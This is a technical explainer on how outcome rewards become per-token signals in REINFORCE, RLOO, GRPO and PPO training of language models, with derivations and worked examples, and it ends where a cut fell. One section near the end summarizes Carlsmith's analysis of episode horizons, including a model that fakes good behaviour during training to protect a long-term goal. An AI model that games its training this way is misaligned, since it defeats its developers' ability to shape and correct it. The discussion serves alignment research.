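# Sequence-level group-relative advantages in GRPO, RLOO and REINFORCE-style training

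## How one reward becomes a training signal for every token

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving its behaviour a numerical score and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. For large language models, it follows pretraining on a very large body of text and, usually, fine-tuning on example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on this stage, describes two common sources of the score. One is a reward model, a separate network trained on people's comparisons of answers. The other is an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution.

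A finished piece of text usually gets a single score. The text may run to thousands of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and training can only change the probabilities with which the model produces each token, so the score has to be turned into many updates. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO, three widely used methods, all do this in much the same way. They compare the score with an estimate of the average score for that prompt and apply the difference equally to every token. This looks crude because a clever step and a blunder in the same answer are treated identically, and much of the argument about these methods concerns how much that harms training.

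### Sampling and scoring a response

Given a prompt $x$ and the text produced so far, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The sampling program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This goes on until the draw yields a special end-of-text token or the text hits a length limit. Everything the model writes for one prompt, from its first token to its last, is the response, $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

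$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, which is reinforcement learning's term for the rule by which a system picks its actions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and most of what follows rests on that:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

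The outcome reward, $R(x, y)$, is a single score for the finished response. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) used a fairly typical one to train models on mathematics problems: 100 points for a correct final answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the requested format, and 0 for anything else. The reasoning before the answer, up to 512 tokens long in some runs, received no separate reward.

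Developers often penalize a model for drifting too far from its starting point. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) subtracts this penalty from the reward, so each response still has a single number.

### One action or many

In the token-level view of a response, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text generated so far. A 500-token response is then a chain of 500 decisions, with a reward of zero after each one except the last.

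The bandit view takes its name from the "one-armed bandit", the slot machine. It treats the prompt as the only state and the entire response as a single action, which receives one reward and ends the episode. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 500, there are $10^{2500}$ possible responses, or arms, but the mathematics doesn't require listing them.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the bandit view suits this kind of training better. When the model adds a token, the new state is just the old text plus that token, unaffected by chance or any other agent, and no reward arrives until the text is complete. The intermediate states exist, but in their view a training method gains nothing by modelling them. Lambert uses the same distinction to classify the methods. RLOO and GRPO normally take the bandit view, while PPO, an older method that estimates a separate value at each token,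 is the standard example of the token-level view.

It would be a mistake to read this as a dispute about what the model should achieve. Both views describe the same probabilities over the same responses, and (so long as a delayed reward counts in full) both lead to the same quantity to maximize, the expected reward:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[ R(x, y) \right]$$

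averaged over the prompts in the training set. The views come apart only over how to work out, from a limited number of samples, which change in the weights would raise $J$.

### The REINFORCE gradient

That change is the gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in which the expected reward rises fastest. Nobody can compute it by going through all possible responses. But there is an identity from elementary calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$, which turns the impossible sum into an average over samples:

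$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right]$$

The method samples some responses, multiplies each one's reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and takes the mean. The reward is used only as a number, so the answer checker doesn't have to be differentiable. This matters because a program that outputs "right" or "wrong" has no useful derivative.

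Now put in the sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right]$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so a reward that multiplies the sum also multiplies each token's term. No separate rule is needed for dividing the reward among tokens. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same expression from the token level. It starts with a general chain of states and actions, in which the environment may respond unpredictably to each action, and shows that the environment terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on the model's weights. For this basic estimator, the sequence-level and token-level views therefore give the same gradient.

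The method is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992) presented in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* as a general class of algorithms for networks with random units. According to the abstract, the weight changes lie along the gradient of expected reward both when the reward is immediate and in "certain limited forms" of delayed reward, so the method roughly covers both descriptions of a response. REINFORCE stands for "reward increment equals nonnegative factor times offset reinforcement times characteristic eligibility", though Lambert suspects that the name came first. In current terms, the nonnegative factor is the learning rate, the offset reinforcement is the reward minus some reference value, and the characteristic eligibility is the gradient of the log-probability.

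Tokens that share a multiplier can still change in probability by different amounts. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the chosen token has probability $p$, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to its raw score is $1 - p$. This factor is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.9 for a token with probability 0.1. Much of a response consists of nearly certain tokens, such as the second half of a long word, and the reward has little effect on their raw scores.

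### Subtracting a baseline

Raw REINFORCE gives updates that are correct on average but very noisy. If four responses earn rewards of 101, 100, 100 and 100, the update pushes up the probability of all four, and pushes the best one only one per cent harder than the others. That small difference is the useful part of the signal. The push common to all four would cancel over infinitely many samples, because probabilities must sum to one and cannot all rise, but with four samples it mostly reflects which responses happened to be drawn.

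The offset deals with this. A baseline $b$ is an estimate of the expected reward, and the method uses $R - b$ in place of $R$. This leaves the expected gradient as it was, so long as $b$ does not depend on the response it is subtracted from:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right] = b \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

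$$= b\, \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The same argument applies to each token, as Shen and colleagues explain. The baseline for a token may depend on the prompt and all the text before that token, but not on the token itself.

A baseline therefore changes neither the objective $J$ nor its gradient. It changes only the variance of the gradient estimates, and a bad baseline can increase that variance. Subtracting 5,000 from the rewards above, for example, would still satisfy the proof but make the estimates far noisier. A good baseline is close to the current model's average reward on the prompt, which the trainer has to estimate.

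One estimate that takes little compute is the running mean of all rewards so far in training, which Ahmadian and colleagues tested among other options. Its weakness is that it doesn't account for the difficulty of each prompt. Nearly every response to an easy prompt scores above the overall mean, and nearly every response to a hard one scores below it, regardless of how the response compares with others to the same prompt.

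PPO (proximal policy optimization), for years the standard method for language models, needs more compute because it also trains a critic, a second network that predicts the expected reward from each partial response. PPO uses the critic to estimate a per-token advantage, which is how much one token raises or lowers the expected final reward, given the text before it. A setting called lambda controls how much that estimate relies on the critic. PPO also reuses each batch of samples for several updates, and its clipping removes a token's gradient once the token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, often 20 per cent, in the direction its advantage favours.

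### Baselines from the group

The alternative is to sample several responses to the same prompt and let them serve as each other's yardstick. Call the $G$ responses sampled for one prompt in one training step the group, with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The leave-one-out baseline for response $i$ is the mean of the other $G - 1$ rewards, and the advantage is what remains:

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

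Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed this baseline in a 2019 workshop paper, *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* The method is called RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out. Each extra response adds a term to the gradient, and the baseline uses rewards the trainer has already computed. Because response $i$ plays no part in its own baseline, the condition in the proof above holds exactly. Ahmadian and colleagues applied the method to training language models on human preferences. They compare the leave-one-out mean to a critic that has no parameters and is rebuilt at every step.

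GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which Shen and colleagues credit to Shao and colleagues (2024), computes something slightly different:

$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G} \sum_{j=1}^{G} (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the whole group from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clipping but drops the critic, which saves the memory a second large network would need.

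The group mean includes $r_i$ itself, so strictly speaking GRPO breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the response. For the subtraction alone this turns out to be harmless. Split the mean into the response's own share and everyone else's:

$$r_i - \bar r = r_i - \frac{r_i}{G} - \frac{1}{G} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G-1}{G} \left( r_i - \frac{1}{G-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j \right) = \frac{G-1}{G}\, A_i^{\text{RLOO}}$$

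The centred value is the RLOO advantage times a constant. Its expected gradient points in the right direction but is too short, by a quarter for groups of four and by about 3 per cent for groups of 32, the size that Butt and colleagues used. A higher learning rate makes up the difference. Lambert gives the same identity with the RLOO advantage written as a constant times the centred value, and treats the constant as normally unimportant in practice. Dividing by $s$, however, changes how much each prompt counts, because $s$ differs from prompt to prompt.

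### Four responses, worked through

A model samples a group of four responses to the prompt "What is 17 × 6?", and only one gives the correct answer, 102. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
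|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends in 102 | 1 | +0.75 | +1 | +1.73 |
| ends in 92 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| ends in 112 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |
| ends in 96 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.58 |

For the correct response, the other three rewards average 0, so its RLOO advantage is 1 − 0 = 1. For each wrong response, the other three average 1/3, so its advantage is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. Each centred value is three quarters of the corresponding RLOO value, as the identity implies, and every column of advantages sums to zero.

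Some programs give different values from those in the last column because they divide by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ when computing the standard deviation. This makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages +1.5 and −0.5. The sample GRPO code in Lambert's book does this because it uses PyTorch's default standard deviation function. It also adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all rewards in a group are identical.

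Each of these numbers is a sequence-level advantage, which is a response's reward minus its baseline (rescaled in GRPO). It applies unchanged to every token of that response. Suppose the response that ended in 92 was "10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 42, so the answer is 92". Both multiplications are right and only the addition is wrong, but under RLOO the tokens of "10 × 6 = 60" get −0.33, the same as the final "92". If the correct response included an irrelevant remark before reaching 102, the tokens of that remark get +1.

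The code for this is short. The program adds up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens, multiplies each sum by that response's advantage, averages over the group and flips the sign to obtain a loss. Automatic differentiation then computes the gradient. Butt and colleagues write out the RLOO version in full, treating the advantages as constants during differentiation. This amounts to ordinary training on the model's own samples, with each sample weighted by its advantage, which can be negative.

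The standard form of GRPO divides each response's sum by its number of tokens before averaging. Tokens within a response still share one value, but if two responses have the same advantage, each token in the longer one gets less weight. In Lambert's example of responses with four and seven tokens, each token counts for 1/4 in the short response and 1/7 in the long one.

How can training make progress if it punishes correct multiplications? The answer lies in repetition. Imagine that the model gets the right answer half the time overall, so that a good baseline is 0.5, and that it succeeds 60 per cent of the time when it begins by splitting 17 into 10 and 7. The opening tokens that commit it to the split will receive +0.5 in six responses out of ten and −0.5 in the other four:

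$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times (-0.5) = 0.1$$

which is exactly the per-token advantage of that choice, 0.6 − 0.5. For tokens further along, the fixed baseline no longer equals the expected reward from that point, but the discrepancy depends only on the text so far, and the baseline proof shows that such terms vanish on average. The shared number is an unbiased stand-in for the finer one, even at the very start of the response.

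It is also a noisy stand-in. In this example, single values vary between +0.5 and −0.5 around a mean of 0.1, so it takes about a hundred responses with that opening for the sample mean to be two standard errors above zero.

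## A summary scored once at the end, and the horizon this sets

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. They used posts whose writers had added a summary of 24 to 48 tokens. Labelers read a post and two candidate summaries and picked the better summary. The team trained a reward model on 64,832 of these comparisons. The difference between the model's scores for two summaries estimates the log-odds that a labeler would prefer the first, so a summary that scores one point higher has an estimated chance of about 73 per cent of being preferred.

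The team then used PPO to train the summarizer to get higher scores, treating each token as one time step. According to a footnote in the paper, the reward model scores only entire summaries, and the episode (one run of the task, from the first action to the reset) ends when the summarizer produces its end-of-text token. Stiennon and colleagues set the discount factor $\gamma$, the number by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay, to 1, so a late reward counts in full.

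The reward also included a penalty for drifting away from the supervised model with which training began:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the supervised model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the summaries close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages the summarizer from settling on a single way of writing.

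Labelers preferred the summaries of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times larger. Some of the gain came from the trained models learning to write longer summaries. After the team controlled for length, the preference for their models fell by about 5 per cent, but labelers still chose the largest model's summaries over the human ones about 65 per cent of the time. A score for the whole summary can reward properties such as length, which no single token determines.

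### A dispute about the word "horizon"

The blogger nostalgebraist, writing about the paper in 2020, doubted that OpenAI needed whole-summary scores, because people can often point to the word that is wrong. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a labeler could mark only "Canada" as bad.

A commenter replied that nostalgebraist's idea sounded like OpenAI's method with a horizon of 1. nostalgebraist agreed that some versions of the idea were similar but objected to the comparison, since OpenAI's method gave its only reward at the end and so didn't really have a horizon. The commenter was puzzled by this, because they understood a horizon as a setting for the number of time steps over which training has to assign credit. By that definition, the horizon would be the length of the text for OpenAI's method and one for nostalgebraist's, and nothing else would have to change.

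nostalgebraist answered that a horizon is worth choosing only when rewards arrive along the way, as points do in an Atari game. With a single final reward, as in OpenAI's summaries or a game of Go, the timing of the reward already fixes the span. A programmer could still write in a shorter one, but there would be no reason to. With a horizon of one token and no other change, the result would be a policy identical to the initial model until the very last token, which would get the credit for the entire reward. The commenter agreed with this.

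The last token of a summary is normally the end-of-text token, so about all that such training could teach is when to stop.

Much of the disagreement came from using one word for two spans. The objective horizon is the span over which rewards count toward the quantity that training maximizes, and nostalgebraist thought the timing of the reward had already determined it. The commenter's definition is closer to the credit horizon, which is how far back from a reward the estimator directly credits earlier tokens for it.

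A method with a critic can maximize the score of a whole summary with a credit horizon of only one token. Suppose the critic predicts the final score correctly after every token. The estimator can then credit each token with the resulting change in the prediction, and carry the actual score back only to the last token. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO have no critic, so they carry the reward back to the first token. If they carried it back by only one token, the first 47 tokens of a 48-token summary would receive no signal.

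### One return at every token

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) formulates the token-level view as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions, with state $s_t = (x, y_{<t})$. The reward $R(x, y)$ is given at the end-of-text token, after which the process stays in a final state with no further reward.

The return-to-go at token $t$ is the sum of the rewards that arrive from that token onward, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay:

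$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k$$

Only the last term is nonzero here, so $G_t = \gamma^{T-t} R$. With $\gamma = 1$, this is $R$ for every $t$, so a summary that scores 1.3 has a return-to-go of 1.3 at every token.

When every token has the same multiplier, the bandit and token-level estimators are equal on every sample, not just on average. Jang (2026) makes this point in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*, correcting his earlier claim on a podcast that treating each token as a separate action was noisier.

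This depends on $\gamma = 1$. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) describes this setting as turning a token-level environment into a bandit one, whereas a lower value such as 0.95 shrinks the reward that reaches early tokens. According to Lambert, nearly all implementations of training from human feedback use $\gamma = 1$.

### From the shared number to the per-token advantage

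A stronger result concerns the per-token advantage, which neither estimator computes. Write $V(s_t)$ for the expected final reward given the text before token $t$, and $Q(s_t, y_t)$ for the expected final reward once that token is in place:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t], \qquad Q(s_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, y_t], \qquad A_t = Q(s_t, y_t) - V(s_t)$$

$A_t$ is the per-token advantage. RLOO gives the token the shared number $R - b$ instead. Now hold the text fixed up to and including token $t$, let the model finish it in every possible way, and average the shared number over those continuations:

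$$\mathbb{E}[R - b \mid s_t, y_t] = Q(s_t, y_t) - b = A_t + \big(V(s_t) - b\big)$$

(For RLOO, $b$ here means the average baseline, since the other responses in the group are independent of how this one continues.) The average is the true per-token advantage plus an offset, which is zero if the baseline equals the expected reward at that point in the text.

Otherwise, the offset still doesn't change the expected gradient. It depends only on the text before token $t$, so by the baseline proof, the offset's contribution averages to zero.

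The remaining step is to put these averages together. The law of iterated expectations allows an average over whole responses to be taken in two stages, first over the continuations of a given text and then over the texts. Once the text up to token $t$ is fixed, the gradient of that token's log-probability is fixed too, so it can come outside the inner average. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its Spinning Up course, uses this argument to replace the return-to-go with $Q$ in the undiscounted case. Here it gives

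$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} (R - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The left side is the bandit view, with one number for the whole response. The right side is the token-level view with a perfect critic, which is not available in practice. Both sides equal $\nabla_\theta J$, the gradient of the expected reward of the whole response.

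So the objective's horizon runs from the first token to the last, without discounting. Suppose an early phrase in a summary raises the expected final score by 0.3 because it leaves room for a detail thirty tokens later. That phrase has a per-token advantage of 0.3, the same as a closing word that immediately raises the expected score by 0.3. Although the method copies one number onto every token, it optimizes each token for its effect on the final score, including any effect through later tokens.

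A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so a program can apply the drift penalty token by token, and the return-to-go is then no longer the same at every token. Lambert notes that many PPO and RLOO programs include the penalty in the reward, while many GRPO programs add it to the loss as a separate term for each token.

If the penalty is folded into the reward, the expected gradient is the same whether the program subtracts the whole penalty at the end or a piece at each token. A token cannot affect the pieces subtracted before it, so those pieces act like a baseline and their contribution to its gradient averages to zero. (The penalty also depends on the weights, but the extra gradient term this adds averages to zero too.) The noise does change. When rewards arrive along the way, as Jang explains, multiplying every token by the total makes credit assignment harder, because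 each token's multiplier includes rewards that came before it.

### "Check" or "skip"

Suppose a model answering a mathematics problem starts with either "check", which commits it to checking its work, or "skip", which commits it to skipping the check, with equal probability. It then writes a filler word, either "so" or "well", which doesn't affect what follows. Responses that begin with "check" are right 80 per cent of the time, and those that begin with "skip" are right 40 per cent of the time. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the baseline is the model's overall success rate, 0.6.

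| Opening | Answer | Share of all responses | Shared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | right | 40% | +0.4 |
| check | wrong | 10% | −0.6 |
| skip | right | 20% | +0.4 |
| skip | wrong | 30% | −0.6 |

The word "check" gets +0.4 in four responses out of five and −0.6 in the fifth:

$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times (-0.6) = +0.2$$

This matches its per-token advantage, which is 0.8 − 0.6. The same sum for "skip" gives −0.2.

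The filler word comes after both openings equally often, so its shared advantage averages 0 over all responses. But within the responses that begin with "check", "so" averages +0.2, even though it contributes nothing to the reward. This is the offset from the derivation, and it arises because the expected reward has risen to 0.8 by that point while the baseline is still 0.6. The offset is harmless on average because "well" also gets +0.2, and the probabilities of the two words have to sum to one, so equal pushes on both cancel.

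Direct calculation confirms the size of the update. Let $p$ be the probability of "check" and let one weight control its log-odds. The expected reward is $0.8p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.4p$, and the derivative of $p$ with respect to its log-odds is $p(1-p)$, or 0.25 at even odds. The true gradient is thus $0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.1$. In the sampled version, the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 when the model picks "check" and −0.5 when it picks "skip", and the average shared advantages are +0.2 and −0.2:

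$$0.5 \times (0.5 \times 0.2) + 0.5 \times (-0.5 \times -0.2) = 0.1$$

No single response gives "check" its true advantage of 0.2, though. Over all responses, the shared advantage is +0.4 with probability 0.6 and −0.6 with probability 0.4, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.24}$, or about 0.49. (Among responses that begin with "check", it is 0.40.) In one in five of the responses that begin with "check", that useful word receives an advantage of −0.6, and the filler word never receives its true advantage of zero. Averaging over eight independent responses still leaves a standard error of 0.17 in the filler's estimated advantage, which is nearly as large as the true advantage of "check". When responses in a group share an opening and then diverge, some of this averaging happens within the group, but a group is small.

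### What equal averages leave open

Jang's correction concerned how fast the noise grows with length. The gradient estimate for a response is a sum of $T$ terms, one per token. The variance of this sum includes the variance of each term and a covariance for each pair of terms. There are $T(T-1)/2$ pairs, which is 1,128 for a 48-token summary and 499,500 for a 1,000-token response, so in the worst case the variance grows with the square of the length.

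That is an upper limit. If every response earned the same reward, for example, the covariances would vanish, because the gradient of a later token's log-probability averages to zero given everything before it. The growth comes from the length of the response, and with one final reward it is the same in both views because they produce the same estimator.

Learners with equal expected gradients can also need very different numbers of samples when their rewards differ. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) compares learning from one reward per sentence with learning from one per token. For a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and a response of $H$ tokens, there are $A^H$ possible responses, and the paper argues that a learner with only sentence-level rewards must try them all to be sure of finding the best. With token-wise rewards, an algorithm exists that needs about $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$ samples, where $\xi$ is a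 number the paper expects to be much smaller than $H$. In a toy case with ten tokens, responses five tokens long and $\xi = 1$, that is 100 samples instead of 100,000.

This advantage is real, but it comes from having more information. The paper derives the token-wise rewards from an idealized powerful model, such as GPT-4, so each reward carries some of that model's knowledge of how good texts continue. Treating each token as an action while still giving a single reward at the end would not reduce the number of samples needed. The bound also assumes a learner that has to search blindly through all responses. A pretrained model starts with high probabilities on sensible text and generalizes from one response to another, so $A^H$ is a poor guide to how many samples OpenAI's summarizer needed.

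### When the equality fails

The proof assumes that the same weights generate the samples and receive the update. PPO and GRPO often reuse a batch for several updates, and after the first update the probabilities the model assigns to those samples have changed. An exact correction would weight each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, which is the product of the ratios for its tokens. PPO and standard GRPO instead weight each token by its own ratio. If all 40 tokens of a response have become 2 per cent more likely, every token's ratio is 1.02, while the ratio for the whole response is about 2.2. After the first update, treating the response as one action therefore gives a different result from treating each token as a separate action.

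Clipping is another departure, because it removes some tokens from the update depending on the sign of their advantage. In the example, the shared advantage of "check" is negative in a fifth of the responses that contain it, while its per-token advantage is positive in all of them. If the word has become much more likely since the batch was drawn, clipping based on the per-token advantage would block any further upward push. Clipping based on the shared advantage would block the upward push in the successful responses but allow the downward push in the failed ones.

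Dividing by the response's length, as the standard form of GRPO does, breaks the argument in a different place. The length depends on tokens still to come, so the weight on an early token varies with how the response turns out. Suppose that responses with "check" run to 300 tokens when they succeed and stop at 100 when they fail. The average weighted advantage of "check" is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{300} - \frac{0.2 \times 0.6}{100} \approx -0.0001$$

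a slight push down on a word that doubles the success rate. The model may still move towards "check", if the push against "skip" is stronger. But the averages are no longer the per-token advantages.

The equality describes the objective Stiennon and colleagues used, but not each of their updates exactly, because they trained with PPO and a learned critic. An imperfect critic, a reused batch or a clipped update can move the weights in a somewhat different direction. The reward still comes once, for the whole summary, and is not discounted.

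### Where the horizon ends

Nothing that happens after the reward enters the objective. *From r to Q* (2024) states the usual convention that a response ends in a terminal state, from which all future rewards are zero. If someone reads a summary instead of the post and misses an appointment as a result, that outcome does not affect the gradient. The same is true of longer runs in which a model calls outside tools, except that the response then includes more steps before the reward.

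But a score can include a guess about later events. The OpenAI researchers judged a summary by how faithfully it would inform someone who could read the summary but not the post. This guess about a future reader influenced the weights, but training used no information about what happened to actual readers afterwards.

Carlsmith (2023) gives reasons to doubt that a model trained this way will care about nothing beyond the end of its text, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. He defines the "incentivized episode" as, roughly, the span of time after an action within which training directly penalizes a model for ignoring consequences. Training can apply this penalty only if the consequences occur and then affect the gradient. If a training run lasts from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode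 cannot be longer than six months, and it may be far shorter.

The "intuitive episode", by contrast, is the natural unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. Carlsmith warns against assuming that the two coincide. In one example he describes, developers call each day an episode, and each day an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. He recounts experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which agents trained with plain policy gradients learned to take the point. Agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, sometimes learned to give the points away almost 90 per cent of the time, even though this method also ignored rewards from later days.

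For REINFORCE on separate prompts, the two spans seem to match, because each summary begins with its own post and its tokens receive only its own score. A single token would be a bad choice of episode. Carlsmith makes a similar point about ordinary pretraining, where a transformer learns to do computations at one position that also help it predict later tokens.

Even a correctly measured episode does not determine what goals the model acquires. The objective horizon specifies only which rewards go into the update, and a model's goal, if it has one, is a property of the network that the updates produce. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes. The model might learn the goal of getting coins within ten minutes or of getting coins over all time. If the two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, they earn the same reward,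 so the reward cannot favour one over the other. Which goal the model learns then depends on other factors, such as which is simpler for the network to represent.

In a companion section, Carlsmith considers how likely the longer goal is. Goals don't usually come with a time limit, and a model that has learned to solve the problem in front of it may still have the goal of getting it solved after its five minutes are up. But training penalizes a long-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. A model that spent its five minutes writing an open letter urging the world to solve the problem in the next century would score badly. Developers can deliberately set up such trade-offs and train against the wrong choice, but he expects this to work less well once a model understands that it is in training, since it might then choose the short-term reward to protect its long-term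 goal.

His definition is unclear in some cases, as he admits. If developers give short-term rewards for decisions that look good for a company's profits in ten years, a model that really pursues ten-year profits might earn the most reward within the episode. We could then naturally say that training pushes towards the longer-term goal, even though the gradient never responds to the actual profits. One reader of the section called the whole concept confused. We don't need to settle this to identify the summarizer's objective horizon, because we can determine it from the rewards that make up $J$.

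The model's goals could also cover a shorter span than the horizon. Carlsmith allows that for much of training a model may be a mix of local habits and competing impulses with no well-defined aim. A summarizer rewarded for its finished text could develop a habit of naming the poster's main worry in the first sentence because summaries that did so scored well, even if it doesn't represent the rest of the summary at all when it writes that sentence.

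## Sequence-level training against PPO, on short and long responses

PPO, which OpenAI used to train its summarizer, computes per-token advantages from its critic using generalized advantage estimation (GAE) (Schulman et al., 2016, cited in Shen et al.). GAE's lambda setting determines how much of the final reward reaches an early token directly and how much comes through the critic. Any comparison between PPO and sequence-level training is therefore partly a comparison between values of lambda.

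### From one-step surprises to an advantage

The critic reads the text so far and predicts the final reward, then predicts it again after the next token. The difference is a one-step surprise, known in the literature as a temporal-difference error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The hat distinguishes the critic's prediction from the true expected reward $V$. Once the response has ended, $\hat V$ is zero. GAE adds up the surprises from token $t$ to the end of the response, with weights that shrink with distance:

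$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l \, \delta_{t+l}$$

Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and a response has three tokens left. The critic predicts 0.6 before the first token, 0.8 after it and 0.7 after the second, and the final reward is 1, so the surprises are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage is its own surprise, 0.2. With $\lambda = 1$, it is the sum of all three, 0.4. With $\lambda = 0.95$, it is $0.2 - 0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.9025 \times 0.3$, or about 0.38.

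At $\lambda = 1$ every prediction after the first enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel:

$$\hat A_t = R - \hat V(s_t)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, PPO's advantage at token $t$ is $R - \hat V(s_t)$, where $\hat V(s_t)$ is the critic's value for the partial response. Replacing $\hat V(s_t)$ with $\hat V(x)$, the critic's value for the prompt alone, gives a sequence-level advantage, $R - \hat V(x)$, which is the same for every token. RLOO estimates the prompt's value from the other responses in the group instead of using a critic. So PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and RLOO both use the full reward in every token's advantage, and apart from clipping they differ only in the baseline.

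Below 1, the critic's later predictions no longer cancel. If $n$ tokens remain after token $t$, collecting the terms gives

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^n R + (1-\lambda) \sum_{k=1}^{n} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat V(s_{t+k}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The weights on the reward and on the critic's later predictions add up to 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default, a reward 100 tokens away has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6 per cent. The other 99.4 per cent is on the predictions, half of it on those within the next 14 tokens.

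Lambda therefore sets the credit horizon without changing the objective. With a perfect critic, later TD errors would average zero, so every value of lambda would give the true per-token advantage on average, and a lower value would only reduce noise. A real critic makes errors in its value estimates, and a lower lambda makes the update depend more on them.

When $\lambda$ is below 1, a poor critic can greatly shrink the advantage of a token far from the end. In the earlier example, the word "check" raises the chance of a right answer from 0.6 to 0.8. Suppose it comes 100 tokens before the end, and the critic has learned nothing about individual responses and always predicts 0.6. The only prediction error then occurs at the last token, so with $\lambda = 0.95$, "check" gets an average advantage of about $0.006 \times 0.2 = 0.0012$ instead of 0.2. If the critic had learned the value of "check",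 the 0.2 would appear in the prediction error at that word, and $\lambda$ would not shrink it.

PPO trains the critic to predict a target, normally $\hat A_t + \hat V(s_t)$, computed with the same lambda. When lambda is 0.95, the target for text 100 tokens from the end consists almost entirely of the critic's later predictions, so the effect of the actual reward takes many updates to spread back that far. When lambda is 1, the target is the final reward.

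### Short responses, and the 2024 case against PPO

Ahmadian and colleagues asked whether training language models on human preferences requires this machinery. They trained two open models of about seven billion parameters each: Pythia-6.9B on OpenAI's Reddit summarization task (TL;DR) and Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH), and Llama-7B on HH only.

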